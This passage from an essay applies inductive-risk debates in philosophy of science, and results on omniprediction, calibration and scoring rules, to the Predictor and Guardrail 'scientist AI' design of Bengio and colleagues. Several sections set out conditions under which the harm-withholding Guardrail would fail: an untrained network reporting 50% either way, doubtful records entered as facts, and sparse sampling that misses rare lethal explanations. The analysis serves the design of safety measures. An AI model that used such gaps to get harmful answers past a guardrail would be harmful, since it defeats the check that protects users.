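Even a scientist whose credences were free of values would have to communicate them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion on the grounds that advisers often have to report their credences on a coarser public scale, such as the standard likelihood phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

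Suppose an adviser can describe the risk of frost only as "low", meaning below 10%, or "medium", meaning 10% to 40%, and her credence is around 10%. If she says "low", growers with seedlings may leave them uncovered, and if she says "medium", growers with cabbages may cover them unnecessarily. She can't choose between the words on her evidence alone, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

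An oracle can avoid most of this problem by printing the number, but how many digits it needs still depends on the stakes. Whole percentages are fine for the growers' forecast, but a 0.4% probability of harm would appear as 0%, even though a guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1% should withhold that answer. The developers can easily print more digits, but it is harder to make the network accurate enough for those digits to mean anything.

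In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz gave a more general argument that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their claims until the remaining uncertainty no longer matters. Scientists already accept some statements, such as that coal burns, without weighing the consequences of being wrong, and a sufficiently hedged claim can be just as secure. A forecaster can give a range of probabilities for frost instead of saying there will be none, or say what follows from a particular model and set of records. Henschen adopts a similar argument from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. When the chance of an earthquake is 5%, seismologists can tell people to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. They need not declare the area safe or order an evacuation.

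An oracle is well suited to hedging, since a machine can state its assumptions with every answer. But a hedge can protect a claim from error by making it too vague to use. If the forecast is that the probability of frost is between 0 and 50%, neither grower learns whether to cover the beds, because both of their thresholds lie inside the range. Hedging by naming the assumptions creates a different problem. The statement "10%, given this prior, this dataset and this network" may be beyond dispute, but a grower can't inspect the network, so she has to decide whether to trust it. And the Guardrail can't hedge its own decision, because it must either release an answer or withhold it.

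### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi also defended value-free science, beginning with *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it, and that only acting on it requires judgements about human welfare. Someone who seeks the truth still has to decide how cautious to be, since more caution means fewer false beliefs but more questions left open. Levi regarded this as a decision about how to pursue the truth, not an ethical one. His reply is incompatible with Jeffrey's, because Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all.

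Henschen illustrates Levi's view with the discovery of the Higgs boson. Physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one like it only about once in 3.5 million tries. They set such a strict standard because they were looking in many places at once, which makes a false signal more likely, because their statistical models might have been slightly wrong, and because a false discovery would have sent later research in the wrong direction. None of these reasons requires weighing one group's interests against another's.

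Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, also defend using purely scientific standards. They argue that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, they say, social values won't either, and may make agreement harder because people disagree about values too. This seems right if the question is what is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to act before the evidence settles the question.

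Levi's distinction could help LawZero where Jeffrey's reply no longer applies, because the developers have to accept some records as facts. They could follow Levi by choosing a standard of caution that serves the accuracy of the whole system. However, Levi's view is most convincing when someone looks at the evidence again before acting. A regulator who reads that scientists believe a chemical is harmless can ask how sure they are and demand more tests. If the developers enter the same belief as a fact, the Predictor will treat it as settled, and the Guardrail may release an answer based on it before anyone reconsiders. The developers would then need to consider what harm a false entry could do, even if they only meant to record what is true.

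### Values inside the model

Philosophers have also applied the argument to machine learning. Koray Karaca, for example, discusses programs that sort people into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. A bank that worries more about unpaid loans will want a different program from one that worries more about turning away good customers. Engineers can build in either preference by making one kind of error count for more during training. Sterkenburg quotes Karaca's conclusion that social values enter such models mainly through this weighting of errors.

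Jeffrey's reply works well here. The engineers could train the program to estimate the probability that a customer will repay, and let each bank choose its own cut-off. They would no longer need to know which mistake each bank most wants to avoid. But this assumes the program can get all the probabilities right. If it can't, someone may still have to decide which customers it should be most accurate about.

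Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that machine learning can be value-laden in less obvious ways, through the assumptions that allow a system to generalise from its data. Sterkenburg agrees that values are unavoidable in practice, but thinks some arguments for this conclusion are hasty. Every learning system needs further assumptions, because data alone never determine what to expect next, but it doesn't follow that those assumptions are moral. For example, if we have examined one sample of a salt and believe that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, we will expect other samples to have the same form, and our reason is a belief about crystals. In practice, designers also choose priors because they make the computation manageable, which is a reason unrelated to truth but needn't favour anyone's interests.

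Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg raise a harder problem in their work on climate models. Scientists build these models over decades, with each generation adding to the last. At every stage they decide which processes to represent most carefully, and those decisions partly reflect what people cared about predicting at the time. The decisions affect both the model's results and the scientists' estimates of how uncertain those results are. There are now so many of these decisions, and they interact in such complicated ways, that nobody can work out what effect the values behind them have had. So scientists can't remove the effect or tell users what it is.

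The best reply comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who thinks this argument exaggerates the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. She also points out that scientists would need to know a great deal to justify a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. If they report a range from 0.3 to 0.4 instead, a past choice that moved the estimate by 0.01 makes no difference to what they report, though a larger effect would still matter.

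A neural network's weights are even harder to interpret than the code of a climate model. Starting from random weights, as LawZero plans to do, would remove one source of inherited values, but its developers would still use methods that other people refined for other purposes, and text that people wrote for their own reasons. If they can afford it, they have one advantage over climate modellers, which is that they can change a design choice, train the network again and compare the answers. If the probability of frost moved from 10% to 11%, neither grower would need to care, but if it moved to 30%, the second grower would, and the developers would need to justify the choice. This test can show that a choice matters without reconstructing why people originally made it.

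The philosopher P. D. Magnus argues that when people rely on opaque algorithms, and so seem to reach conclusions without making any value judgement of their own, the values involved may be those of institutions or of people who made decisions in the past. This fits the oracle well, because neither the machine nor the user is making a moral judgement when it reports a probability of 10%. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the people who decided how to build the machine, rather than to the machine or its user at that moment.

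### What would a perfect scientist do?

All these objections might show only that real scientists and engineers fall short of an ideal. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) asks whether the argument would defeat value-free science even for Rudner's perfect scientist. He imagines an ideal Bayesian agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the progress of science first. She must make a methodological choice, such as whether to use a certain model. She gives the scientific benefits of each option a weight *T* and all other benefits a weight 1 − *T*, so her choice is value-free if *T* = 1.

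She can set *T* = 1, so Dressel concludes that the argument doesn't show that she *must* use moral values. He grants that values may be hidden in her probabilities. The probability that a climate model will predict harmful impacts correctly depends on what counts as an impact, and therefore on what people think is worth protecting. But once people have decided what counts, she can work out the probability without any further value judgement.

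Dressel doesn't think the perfect scientist *should* always ignore moral values. Suppose two options are equally good for science, but one is better for public health. Betz suggested that a scientist could roll a die. Dressel thinks this would be irrational and blameworthy, because she could do some good without making the science any worse. He adds that such ties are more common than they seem, especially in young fields and wherever the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If one option is clearly better for science, however, he thinks she should choose it. The philosopher Matthew Brown disagrees, and argues that values can have a legitimate role even when the evidence favours one side.

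Dressel's defence works better for the exact posterior than for a trained network. Once the prior and the data are fixed, no one's values can affect the posterior. But developers training a network to approximate it will often face something like a tie, for instance between two versions that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes.

Dressel would advise choosing the version whose mistakes do less harm. But under Bengio and colleagues' rule against rewarding a Predictor for its effects, developers can't choose between versions based on what happened after release. So the rule sometimes requires them to ignore the very information that Dressel thinks it would be wrong to ignore. They could still decide before training that accuracy about poisons matters more than accuracy about football, as long as they didn't favour one answer over another. That would be a value judgement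 that Dressel's perfect scientist could make with a clear conscience.

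## When is one probability enough for every user's decision?

Even if the developers got everything right and nobody's stakes influenced the Predictor's probabilities, the claim that one probability is enough for every user's decision would still need an argument. The same mistake has different consequences for a bank, a gardener and a guardrail, so it isn't obvious that they can all rely on the same number. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 2021 under the name omniprediction and have proved many results about it.

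### What the true probability can do

Engineers usually choose a loss function before they train a model. A loss function measures how bad each action is under each outcome, and different losses can call for different predictions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes a quantity that is zero with probability 40% and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54, but under absolute error it is the median, 0.83, and knowing one isn't enough to work out the other.

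Probabilities avoid this problem. Take an event that either happens or doesn't, and let *p* be its true probability given everything the predictor knows about the case. If an action *t* costs ℓ(1, *t*) when the event happens and ℓ(0, *t*) when it doesn't, its expected cost is

*p* ℓ(1, *t*) + (1 − *p*) ℓ(0, *t*).

The user supplies the loss ℓ, the predictor supplies the probability *p*, and the user picks the action with the smallest expected loss. The growers' cost threshold is the special case with two actions. Because the user gets the best action in each case, no other rule based on the same information can do better on average, so the predictor doesn't need to know anyone's losses. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, make the same point for any utility function.

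This assumes that the user's action doesn't change the probability and that she knows nothing relevant that the predictor doesn't. A grower whose beds lie against a warm wall needs a probability of frost for beds against warm walls. If she cares how hard it freezes, not just whether it freezes, she needs a probability for each degree of frost.

Real predictors only approximate the true probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that, for users whose losses range from 0 to 1, using a predictor instead of the true probabilities raises expected loss by at most twice the average distance between the two. But this distance can shrink very slowly as the data grows. If the probability may depend on ten features of a case in any reasonably smooth way, halving the distance can take about 4,000 times as much data.

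### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is much easier to achieve, but it guarantees less, as we saw with the forecaster who said 10% every evening. If half of all days are sure to be wet and the rest sure to be dry, someone who says 50% every morning is also calibrated, but equally unhelpful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) use a similar contrast to separate calibration from accuracy.

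*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more useful calibrated forecaster, who says 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. People who follow this forecaster make the right choice about the umbrella on 80% of days. They would be right on half the days with the constant 50% forecast, and every day with a forecaster who always knew whether it would rain.

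Calibration still gives two guarantees to a user who takes the numbers at face value. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the first "no surprises" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, meaning that she loses, on average, exactly what she expected to lose. They call the second "no regrets", meaning that no other way of responding to the same numbers would have served her better. But she may have information besides the number, such as where her garden is.

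Suppose a district has equally many hilltop and valley gardens. The chance of frost is 2% on the hilltops and 18% in the valley, and the forecaster tells everyone 10%. That is the average of the two, so the forecast is calibrated. A third grower has lettuces worth 1,000 euros, which he can cover for 50. A miss costs him 950 euros more than covering would have, so his cost threshold is 5%, and he covers his beds. This is the right decision if he lives in the valley, but not if he lives on a hilltop. There, the expected cost of a mistake is 49 euros if he covers the beds and 19 if he leaves them bare, so following the forecast costs him 30 euros a night on average. The grower with cabbages, whose threshold is 25%, is right to leave his beds bare in either place.

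### Multicalibration and omniprediction

In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, multicalibration, to keep predictors from treating some groups of people unfairly. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within each of them. In each group, the event should happen to about 10% of the members who receive a 10% forecast. The district forecaster fails this test, because only 2% of the hilltop gardens with a 10% forecast get frost.

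Formally, let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let *f*(*x*) be the forecast for a case with features *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multicalibration requires, for every *g* in the collection,

E[*g*(*x*)(*y* − *f*(*x*)) | *f*(*x*)] = 0.

The functions can also take values between 0 and 1, so they can represent decision rules, such as what share of the bed to cover in each garden.

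Gopalan and colleagues define an omnipredictor relative to a family of losses, a comparison class *C* of decision rules, and an error term δ. For every loss in the family, a user who turns the predictor's probabilities into actions must do nearly as well as the best rule in *C*:

expected loss using *f* ≤ lowest expected loss of any rule in *C* + δ.

This is demanding because the best rule can be different for each loss, while *f* has to stay the same.

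Their main theorem is that a predictor that is multicalibrated for *C* is an omnipredictor for a large family of convex losses. A loss is convex if a compromise between two actions never costs more than the average of their costs. For example, covering half a bed mustn't cost more than the average of covering all of it and none of it. The theorem also limits how steeply the loss can change with the action, and calls this limit *B*. Finally, it allows the multicalibration to be approximate. Among cases with the same forecast, the covariance between a rule's actions and the outcomes must be at most α in size, averaged over the forecasts. Then

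δ = 2α*B* + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for losses that are too steep in places, and is zero for the growers.

The lettuce grower's *B* is 950 euros, so if α is 0.001, he does at most 1.90 euros a night worse than with the best rule in *C*. For the grower with seedlings, who loses 2,000 euros from a miss, the limit is 4 euros a night. The same predictor therefore gives a weaker guarantee to people with more at stake, so how small α should be depends on who uses it.

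The proof takes all the cases with the same forecast, say 10%, and asks whether any rule in *C* could beat a user who simply acts on the forecast. It has three steps:

1. Replace the rule's actions by two averages, one over the cases where frost came and one over the cases where it didn't. Because the loss is convex, this can only make the rule look better.
2. Replace these two averages by a single overall average. Multicalibration means that the rule's actions are almost unrelated to frost within this set of cases, so the two averages were nearly equal and the change costs little. This step produces the term 2α*B*.
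3. The rule now takes one action in all these cases. Frost comes in 10% of them, so the best single action is the one the user already worked out from the forecast.

The second step fails for the district forecaster. Among gardens with a 10% forecast, the rule "cover only in the valley" is clearly related to frost. A lettuce grower with a bed in each place would lose an average of 30 euros per bed by following this rule and 45 euros by following the forecast.

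So the theorem covers only the rules that someone thought to include in *C*. If no rule in *C* distinguished hilltops from valleys, the forecaster could keep giving everyone 10%. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three switches, each on or off at random, and an event that happens when an even number are on. No weighted sum of the switches is correlated with the event, so a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly multicalibrated for all such sums. The simple rule "predict the event if at least two switches are on" is right three times out of four, while someone with only the forecast is right half the time. The developers could fix this if they thought to add such yes-or-no rules to *C*.

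The theorem also concerns average losses over many cases drawn from the same population as the data. It therefore suits frost and credit risk, but it is much less informative about a kind of disaster that has never happened, where the Predictor would have to rely on its theories and its prior.

### The price of serving everyone

Early methods needed far more data to train a predictor for all users than to train a predictor for one. To bring the error down to ε, a 2023 method needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so reducing the error tenfold took ten billion times as much data. For a single loss, the number is proportional to 1/ε², so the same reduction takes only a hundred times as much.

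*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) nearly closed this gap for a very broad family of losses. It builds on an argument about an imaginary world in which outcomes follow the predictor's own probabilities. In that world, acting on the forecasts is optimal. Suppose that moving to the real world changes the expected loss from following the forecasts, or from following any rule in *C*, by at most ε. Then acting on the forecasts in the real world has an expected loss at most 2ε higher than that of the best rule in *C*. This condition is weaker than full multicalibration, which needs about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups grows with the precision required, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). Gibbs and Tibshirani found, in simulations and on sales data, that methods based on multicalibration did worse than more direct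 ones.

Many of the predictors that needed the least data chose their forecasts partly at random. Suppose one garden always freezes and another never does. A forecaster could give the first owner a 67% chance of frost two times out of three and a 33% chance otherwise, and do the reverse for the second owner. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an owner who asks twice may get two different answers. Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that predictors can avoid this randomness without needing more data, apart from logarithmic factors.

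Users may also care about different populations. Hilltop growers, for example, care only about hilltops. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under mild assumptions, serving infinitely many losses on infinitely many populations can need about as much data as serving one loss on one population.

Serving every user is harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies users who would otherwise follow a linear rule, which acts on a weighted sum of the features. For a yes-or-no event, one weighted sum, converted into a probability, is enough to match the best linear rule for every loss in a broad family. With *K* outcomes, it can take up to *K* − 1 sums. For an error of ε, the paper's general method needs about 1/ε² examples with two or three outcomes,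 but about 1/ε^(*K*−1) with more. If a guardrail had to distinguish six degrees of harm, a tenfold smaller error would take 100,000 times as much data. Nobody yet knows whether this growth is unavoidable. The method is still a large improvement on an earlier one, cited in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), which needs roughly 1/ε²⁶ examples for six outcomes.

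### Which users an error hurts

An error in a probability matters only if it changes what someone does. Let *q* be the true probability and μ the user's cost threshold, *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is again the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a miss. The expected cost of not acting, minus that of acting, is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*a* = (*a* + *b*)(*q* − μ).

If her threshold *q* lies between the reported probability and the true probability μ, the forecast leads her to the wrong decision, and she loses (*a* + *b*) times the distance between *q* and μ. Otherwise she loses nothing, however bad the forecast is.

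On the hilltop, where the forecaster says 10% and the true probability is 2%, the lettuce grower loses 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 euros. A grower with seedlings would lose about 9 euros, since her threshold of 2.4% is just above the true probability.

Small errors can therefore be almost harmless or quite costly, depending on how they are distributed. Suppose a forecaster's numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each is one percentage point too low. A user for whom *a* + *b* is 1,000 euros makes the wrong choice on about one night in a hundred and loses an average of 5 euros when she does, or 5 cents a night overall. If the forecaster instead says 10% every night and the truth is always 11%, the average error is still one point, but a user with the same *a* + *b* and a threshold just above 10% loses almost 10 euros every night.

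In 2024 Hu and Wu proposed measuring calibration error by this kind of damage. Their measure, calibration decision loss, is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) derives it by taking the largest loss over all such decision problems. Hu and Wu proved that it is at least the square of the average calibration error and at most twice that error.

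Nobody can estimate this quantity reliably from a sample. If a forecaster gives a different number every day, such as 43.127% and then 43.128%, each number occurs only once. With hindsight, one could reinterpret each number as whatever happened that day, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to have caused users large losses. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both cover every user who takes the numbers at face value and avoid this problem. They propose that users round the forecasts before acting on them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues instead consider only simple reinterpretations, such as those that keep the forecasts in the same order. In Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, a measure of this kind stopped tracking users' losses when the best reinterpretation changed the order.

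Rounding works well for umbrellas but less well for a guardrail. If the measured error is 0.01, the guarantee is that no user loses more than 0.04, on a scale where the payoffs run from 0 to 1. For a guardrail where a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, a miss loses 1 and a false alarm loses 0.001, so a loss of 0.04 is as bad as 40 false alarms per answer. Withholding every answer would lose at most one false alarm per answer. To guarantee a smaller loss than that, the developers would need a measured error below about 0.00025. The precision of the estimate improves roughly with the square root of the number of recorded outcomes, so they would need something like 16 million outcomes, and nobody has such a record for answers about deadly toxins.

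Developers who know the threshold need much less testing. If the guardrail is supposed to release only answers with a risk below 0.1%, but the released answers have a risk of 0.5%, then about five of every thousand should lead to harm, instead of fewer than one. This test takes little effort because it checks the probabilities only where one particular user needs them. Testers therefore almost have to know the users' stakes, even though the predictor can work without that information.

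### Probabilities inferred from choices

So far we have assumed that the user knows her own losses and the predictor states its probabilities. Decision theorists have tried to infer both losses and probabilities from people's choices, but this is impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose a grower will pay up to 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if there is frost. If a euro is worth the same to her with or without frost, her credence in frost is 10%. But frost might leave her short of money and make a euro worth twice as much to her. At a price of 10 euros, she would then gain 2 × 90 if there was frost and lose 10 if there wasn't, so she would break even at a credence of 1/19, or about 5.3%. More bets of this kind wouldn't show which credence she has, because her choices depend only on the ratio of two products: her credence in frost times the value of a euro to her if there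 is frost, and the same product for no frost.

Utilities that vary like this with what happens are called state-dependent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed the difficulty in 1990, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* includes them in a longer literature on why choices alone can't reveal true probabilities. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that preferences satisfying certain standard axioms fit every belief that gives each possibility a nonzero probability, provided we choose the utilities to match. The usual remedy is to assume that utilities don't depend on the state. But *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) argues that this assumption is a reasonable way to find out what someone really believes only when we are confident that she has no stake in which state occurs.

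A predictor scored on outcomes is easier to check, because it states its probabilities instead of leaving us to infer them from its bets. If its training gave double weight to frost, so that it forecast 18% when the right answer was 10%, its record would show the mistake, because frost would follow only about 10% of those forecasts. But this check needs many similar events. The outcome of a single possible catastrophe can't show whether 18% was an honest estimate or a 10% estimate raised because someone feared the catastrophe. In that case we have to rely on how the system was trained, and in particular on training that doesn't reward it for one outcome over another.

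The problem remains for AI agents that people know only by their actions. If an agent refuses to help with a chemical procedure, it may consider harm likely, or it may consider harm unlikely but very bad. A user who wants to apply her own values needs to know which, and she can't tell from the agent's actions alone.

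## Which value judgements go into training and running the predictor?

A perfect predictor would serve every user equally well, so its developers would never have to put one user's needs above another's. But a real network makes errors, and its developers influence where those errors fall when they choose how to score it and what to train it on. Their choice of prior and data also determines which answer counts as correct.

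### How a scoring rule weights users

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes. The two best-known are the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If someone forecasts a 10% chance of frost and there is frost, the penalty is 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under log loss.

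Every rule of this kind is a weighted mixture of the losses of users with different cost thresholds. To see this, scale each user's costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs *c*, a miss costs 1 − *c*, and the user's cost threshold is *c*. As Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, set out, any proper score that gives a perfect forecast no penalty can be written as

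score = ∫ (loss of the user with threshold *c*) × *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1,

where the weight *w*(*c*) is never negative. Conversely, any such weights define a proper score. According to the history in Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Shuford and colleagues found the integral in 1966, and Schervish recognised in 1989 that it runs over decisions with different cost ratios.

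The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Log loss gives threshold *c* the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.1%. This spreads the weight evenly over log-odds, so users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together count for about as much as users with thresholds between 1% and 10%. Under the Brier score, the first group counts for a tenth as much as the second.

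As we saw, only users whose thresholds lie between the reported probability and the true one lose anything from an error. If we add up their losses with the weights *w*(*c*), we get the expected penalty in excess of a perfect forecast. For a true probability *q* and a report *r*, the excess is (*q* − *r*)² under the Brier score, and under log loss it is

*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

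Both are zero only when *r* = *q*, so a perfect predictor wins under either rule. But two imperfect predictors can change places. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, with true rates of 1% and 50%, and each predictor gets one of them wrong:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast when the true rate is 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Forecast when the true rate is 50% | 50% | 60% |
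| Excess log loss in the cases it gets wrong | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Excess Brier score in the cases it gets wrong | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Averaging over all cases halves each excess but doesn't change the ranking. Developers who use log loss will choose B, and those who use the Brier score will choose A.

A's error hurts users with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, who think a miss is roughly 100 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For example, a guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1% would release answers that have a 1% chance of causing harm. The expected loss from releasing each one exceeds that from withholding it by the equivalent of about nine false alarms. B's error hurts users with thresholds between 50% and 60%, for whom a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss. A tomato grower who loses 55 euros if she picks early and no frost comes, and 45 if she leaves the crop out in a frost, would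 pick when she shouldn't. Each time, she would lose an average of 5 euros more than if she had left the tomatoes out.

Whether A's error is worse than B's depends on how we compare the users. If we scale each user's possible losses to add up to 1, B's error is worse, because the tomato grower loses 0.05 from it and the guardrail loses only 0.009 from A's. If we measure losses in false alarms, A's error is worse, because the guardrail's loss equals nine false alarms and the grower's equals less than a tenth of one. We can't settle mathematically which scale is right, because that depends on how bad a false alarm is for one user compared with the other.

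Gibbs and Tibshirani minimise the largest loss over all thresholds instead of an average, so they don't have to choose weights. But they still need to put the losses on a common scale. If the penalties for errors add up to 1, the worst-affected user loses almost 0.01 under A and almost 0.1 under B, so their criterion would favour A, which is the wrong predictor for the guardrail.

*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) gives the best general defence of log loss. It sets limits on the weights of any smooth proper score that is convex in the reported probability. These limits imply that no such score gives any threshold more than a fixed multiple of the weight that log loss gives it, so a predictor with a very small excess log loss must also do well under all those scores. The reverse isn't true, since A's excess is about 370 times as large under log loss as under the Brier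 score. Log loss is therefore a sensible choice for developers who don't know who their users will be, though it still leaves the tomato grower worse off.

Developers often give these questions little thought. Flores and colleagues point out that developers train with squared error or log loss largely because these are easy to differentiate, then often pick the final model by its accuracy, the share of yes-or-no classifications it gets right. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy gives all the weight to a single threshold, 50%. In the example, A, B and a perfect predictor would all have an expected accuracy of 74.5%.

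### Favouring users without favouring outcomes

As the earlier frost example showed, giving one outcome double weight distorts the forecast. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) confirms this for a broad class of proper scores. But giving some thresholds more weight than others leaves the true probability as the best report. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a classifier trained with log loss has no goals, because the objective is a natural consequence of making observations. So log loss doesn't exaggerate the chance of frost, but it makes accuracy matter more for some people than for others.

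In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues allow any training objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior. This excludes scores that ignore some thresholds entirely. For example, Flores and colleagues propose a score for doctors that counts only thresholds within a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. Predictor A would get a perfect result under that score, because 0.01% and 1% are both below the range. The 2026 design would still allow the Brier score, log loss and countless other scores that weight thresholds differently.

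### Which questions get the most practice

The training objective in the 2026 paper is a weighted average of the losses on individual questions. Under Requirement 5.17, developers must reserve a minimum share of the weight for safety-relevant questions. These are the queries the Guardrail would run about a chosen harmful event, and they must cover every released answer that could change that event's probability. Developers therefore have to specify the harm before they train the network.

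Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues write that the choice of harm "impacts only the deployed Guardrail and our analysis of the system". That can't be quite right if that choice also determines what the network is trained to predict. This matters when people start to worry about a new harm, because developers can quickly add it to the Guardrail's code, but the network may have had little training in predicting it.

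How much the predictor should practise on a subject depends on how bad its errors there would be. Suppose the squared error on a subject is inversely proportional to the amount of practice, and an error about toxins is 100 times as bad as an equally large error about football. Then the total damage is smallest if toxins get ten times as much practice as football. Someone who thinks the error about toxins is 10,000 times as bad would give them a hundred times as much. How broadly the harm is defined matters too. If the harm is severe damage to someone's mental health, a vast number of ordinary conversations could affect its probability, and a fixed share of the training would leave little practice for each.

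Bengio and colleagues require these weights to be consequence-invariant. Developers can train the predictor more on some subjects, but they can't favour one answer over another. For example, if they give extra training to questions about a coin landing heads, they must give as much to the same questions about tails.

Errors on neglected subjects could still lean one way, depending on the network's initial probabilities. The 2026 paper mentions setting a new network's log-odds near zero (probabilities near 50%) so that it won't dismiss harms it hasn't yet learned about. This makes sense for a guardrail that withholds answers above a fixed probability of harm. But the Guardrail in the 2026 design compares the probability of harm with and without the answer. If the network has learned nothing and gives 50% in both cases, the Guardrail detects no increase and releases the answer.

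### The prior and its language

Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it "in some chosen language". In the 2025 paper they call the choice of language an important question but don't answer it.

The choice of language can have a large effect on the probabilities. Douglas's dioxin case has two models, one with a safe dose and one without. Suppose the safe-dose model takes 20 bits in one language and the other model takes 25, while in a second language the lengths are reversed. The safe-dose model then starts out 32 times as probable as the other in the first language, and 1/32 as probable in the second. Five experiments are then run, and each gives a result that is twice as likely if there is no safe dose. A Bayesian who uses the first language now considers the two models equally probable, while one who uses the second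 is 99.9% sure that no dose is safe.

Theories in the 2026 design can use ordinary language as well as mathematics and code. Ordinary languages have short names for things people have often needed to talk about. "Overdose" is one word, but a harm that nobody has named may take a paragraph to describe. A prior based on the length of ordinary descriptions would give the unnamed harm a much lower starting probability, even if nobody had ever judged it much less likely. The developers could measure length in a formal language instead, but they would have to choose which one.

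A preference for short descriptions also makes complicated accidents less probable at the start. For example, the theory that a medicine does harm only in combination with another medicine and a particular diet takes longer to state than the theory that it is harmless. If it takes ten more bits, it starts out about a thousand times less probable. This may often be reasonable, since most elaborate theories are false. But the number of extra bits depends on the language in which the theories are stated. In another language it could be three, and the theory would start out only eight times less probable.

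### Facts, claims and missing records

The developers also have to decide which records to enter as facts and which as claims. A Bayesian gives every recorded fact a probability of 1, so no later evidence can count against it.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a product contains no toxin, and one such report in 200 is wrong. If the developers enter the report as a claim, the Predictor can learn how reliable these laboratories are and give a 0.5% probability that the product is toxic. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.1% will then withhold advice to swallow it. If the developers enter the absence of toxin as a fact, the probability falls to zero and the guardrail releases the advice. For someone with a threshold of 2.4%, like the grower with seedlings, the choice makes no difference because both probabilities are below it. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the database too, since how reliable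 a record must be before it is entered as a fact depends on the lowest threshold among the people who will rely on it.

Developers can easily avoid this problem for measurements by recording what the instrument displayed, which is hardly ever in doubt, and having the Predictor estimate how often such readings are wrong. They can't do this for everything, because Bengio and colleagues want the data to include some statements recorded directly as facts, so that the Predictor learns what factual statements mean. But proofs and program outputs can serve that purpose at much lower risk than findings about toxicity.

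Entering doubtful records as claims affects some harms more than others. Poisoning can enter the data as a fact because instruments can detect poison in a blood sample, but pain and humiliation usually enter as claims because we learn about them mainly from what people tell us. The Predictor can still become confident that a treatment is painful if many unconnected patients report it, but only when that many patients have had the chance to complain.

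Some harms leave no records, usually because nobody with the money to measure them wanted to know about them. The 2026 design models how each record entered the dataset, but that can't supply the missing measurements, as with the sleeping drug in Johnson's example. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become informative enough as the dataset grows without limit, but they leave open whether any actual dataset contains enough information about the hazards that matter.

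### How much computation a question gets

The Predictor uses more computation when it averages an answer over more sets of the Explainer's hidden statements. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty that more computation would remove "computational uncertainty". How much of it remains depends on how much computation the developers are willing to use for each question.

Suppose someone asks about a chemical procedure that is harmless according to 99% of the plausible explanations of the evidence and certainly lethal according to the other 1%. The correct probability of harm is 1%. If the system samples ten explanations, it has a 90% chance of missing all the lethal ones and reporting a probability of zero. With 500 samples, the chance of missing the danger falls below 1%.

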